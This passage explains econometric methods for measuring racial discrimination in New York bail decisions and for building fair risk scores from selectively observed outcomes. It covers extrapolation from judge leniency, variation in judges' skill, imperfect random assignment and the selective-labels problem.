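Discrimination accounts for 62% of the 6.8-point gap by even the lowest estimate. By that estimate, 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants, and stricter judges discriminated more. To close the gap, judges would have had to release about 2,609 more Black defendants a year. When the researchers also adjusted for criminal history, charges and other recorded attributes, the estimate fell by 17%, which suggests that some of the discrimination works through those attributes.

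Because only a minority of defendants are detained, a difference of a few percentage points in average risk implies a large difference in risk among those detained. The straight line implies that about 55% of detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct, and the local linear curve implies about 67%. For white defendants, the figures are 58% and 61%. Which group of detained defendants was riskier therefore depends on the curve, though both curves indicate discrimination.

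The finding that judges discriminated is more certain than the estimate of how much they did. If white defendants' risk is 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for there to be no discrimination, and about 93% of detained Black defendants would have to have committed misconduct if released. Arnold and colleagues also calculated ranges without extrapolating beyond lenient judges. At a release rate of 80%, discrimination could be from two to nine points, and at 90%, from four to seven.

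They tested the extrapolation on the misconduct rate predicted from recorded attributes, which they could calculate for every defendant. The extrapolated averages were close to the true ones. The 95% confidence interval from the local linear curve contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed the one for white defendants. This is encouraging, but it cannot show that the method works equally well for things judges notice that aren't recorded.

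A further model suggests that discrimination arose both because some judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard and because judges responded to Black defendants' higher average risk, which economists call statistical discrimination. In simulations, applying release quotas based on the researchers' estimates to every judge nearly eliminated discrimination. Quotas that equalized release rates led to slight discrimination against white defendants.

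### Risk scores corrected for missing outcomes

Measuring discrimination requires only each group's average risk, but risk scores require a prediction for each person. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, extended their method to linear scores, which are weighted sums of a person's attributes. They call such a score discriminatory if it is higher on average for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential, Y(1).

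The size of the difference is

Σ_k Γ_k β_k

where β_k is the weight on attribute k, and Γ_k is how much higher that attribute is for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same Y(1). Suppose that among such people, 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants have a prior felony conviction, perhaps because of biased policing. If a conviction adds 15 points to the score, this attribute alone raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 0.10 × 15, or 1.5 points.

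The correction subtracts Γ_k from every Black defendant's value of attribute k before fitting the model. In the example, a conviction then counts as 0.9 instead of 1 for a Black defendant, and no conviction counts as −0.1. Once every attribute has the same average in both groups at each value of Y(1), no choice of weights can produce this kind of discrimination.

Γ_k depends on Y(1) for detained defendants too, but only through averages, such as the share of all defendants who have a prior felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. The researchers calculated the corresponding share among each judge's released defendants and extrapolated to full release, as they did for average risk. With 12 attributes, they needed 14 such averages, and any of these estimates could be wrong.

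A conventional model, fitted to released defendants without using race, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model removed this difference and had a 12.1% lower mean squared error, which Arnold and colleagues call a rare "free lunch". But the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the discrimination then increased the error slightly, as we would expect.

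The missing outcomes mattered less for fairness. When the researchers built fair models from released defendants alone, the remaining discrimination was small and statistically insignificant. Courts without suitable random assignment of judges may still be able to remove much of the disparity, though New York's results may not hold elsewhere.

This model conflicts with the idea of equal treatment behind the adjusted predictor. It requires each new defendant's race, and it gives different scores to a Black defendant and a white defendant with identical records. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that its legal status is unclear. A court that used it could better defend itself against a claim of disparate impact, but might face a claim of disparate treatment. The adjusted predictor would leave part of a gap like the 2.5-point one in place.

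### When judges differ in skill

Extrapolation can fail if judges differ in how well they identify risky defendants, as well as in how many people they release. In the three-judge example, a judge who released people at random would see 18% misconduct, whatever the release rate. The three judges' rates are eight, five and two points lower because the judges can partly tell who is risky.

Now suppose that the more lenient judges are also less skilled, so that the middle judge's advantage is three quarters as large as before and the lenient judge's is half as large. Their misconduct rates become 14.25% and 17%. The straight line then gives 19.6%, although average risk is still 18%. If the more lenient judges were instead more skilled, the result would be too low.

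Arnold and colleagues show in a simple model that a straight line works if average skill is the same at every level of leniency, and a quadratic curve works if average skill changes steadily with leniency. In the example, the quadratic recovers exactly 18%. Fitting several curves, as they did in New York, is therefore a sensible precaution, although the more flexible curves give less precise estimates.

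There is good evidence that judges vary in skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random.

Differences in skill are a bigger problem for studies that use judges to estimate the effect of a decision, such as whether detention makes people more likely to plead guilty. These studies usually assume that judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in their cutoff for release. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) cites an argument by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu that the data must then look as if every judge had the same skill. The paper proposes a weaker assumption that lets judges with different characteristics, such as race and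 political party, differ in skill.

*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of what can go wrong. Judges decide whether people are liable for negligence, and 60% of the people are negligent. The most accurate judge finds 59% of people liable, but only 5% of the careful ones. The least accurate finds 51% of people liable, including 45% of the careful ones. The judge who seems stricter overall is much more lenient toward careful people.

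In the example, a wrongful finding doubles a careful person's chance of being negligent later, from 10% to 20%. Of the 400 careful people, 42 would be negligent later under the accurate judge and 58 under the inaccurate one. A researcher who compared the two judges using these people alone would conclude that more findings of liability make people more careful, when they make people less careful.

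Arnold and colleagues' method does not require judges to rank defendants in the same order, but it can still fail if judges' skill is related to their leniency in a way that the fitted curve does not capture.

### Imperfect lotteries and other effects of judges

Departures from random assignment matter most for the lenient judges. If the lenient judge in the example happened to work shifts with safer defendants, and saw 14% misconduct instead of 16%, the straight line would give 15.7% at full release instead of 18%, turning a 2-point error into a 2.3-point error.

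New York judges can request particular days or shifts, so Arnold and colleagues compared judges within the same court and period. They then tested whether defendants' recorded attributes predicted which judge they got. If judges were assigned at random, a relationship at least as strong as the one they found would appear about 30% of the time for white defendants and about 10% of the time for Black defendants. These results are compatible with random assignment but do not prove it, especially for Black defendants.

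The method also requires that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whether to release someone. But judges also set bail amounts, and a defendant who has paid a large sum may be more likely to return to court. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier research that found no such effect. They also repeated the analysis with D defined as release without bail. Discrimination then accounted for 3.2 points of a 5.8-point racial gap, or about 55%, close to the 62% in the main analysis.

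Another problem is that new arrests depend on the police. If officers are quicker to arrest Black defendants than white defendants for the same offenses, the records overstate Black defendants' risk, and the estimate of discrimination is too low. Counting only missed court dates, which avoids this bias, gave similar results. It also matches New York law, which required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court.

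### Defendants whom no judge releases

Some researchers have tried to rely less on extrapolating from the shape of a curve. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) applies linear programming to the published rates for New York's judges to find the lowest and highest average misconduct under universal release that fit the data. Rambachan and colleagues (2025), whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, calculate bounds on a predictor's performance under different restrictions on hidden selection. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* uses the decision-maker as an instrumental variable to study what can be learned about a classifier from records that include outcomes for only some cases.

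*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* instead proposes learning from agreement between judges. If many judges would consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the analyst treats the missing outcome as misconduct. In the three-judge example, doing this for all 200 people whom the lenient judge jailed would raise the estimated average risk to 24.4%, the highest value the data allow. The method makes sense if judges agree because these defendants are dangerous, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the software will learn that prejudice. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all methods of filling in such outcomes depend on unverifiable assumptions.

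The lack of overlap may have little effect on estimates of average risk. The kinds of cases in which New York judges almost always deny bail, such as murder, kidnapping, arson and high-level drug sales, make up about 0.8% of the sample. Even if judges detained all of these defendants, their unknown outcomes could change average risk by at most about 0.8 percentage points. But a risk score for a murder suspect would be based almost entirely on the records of people accused of other crimes.
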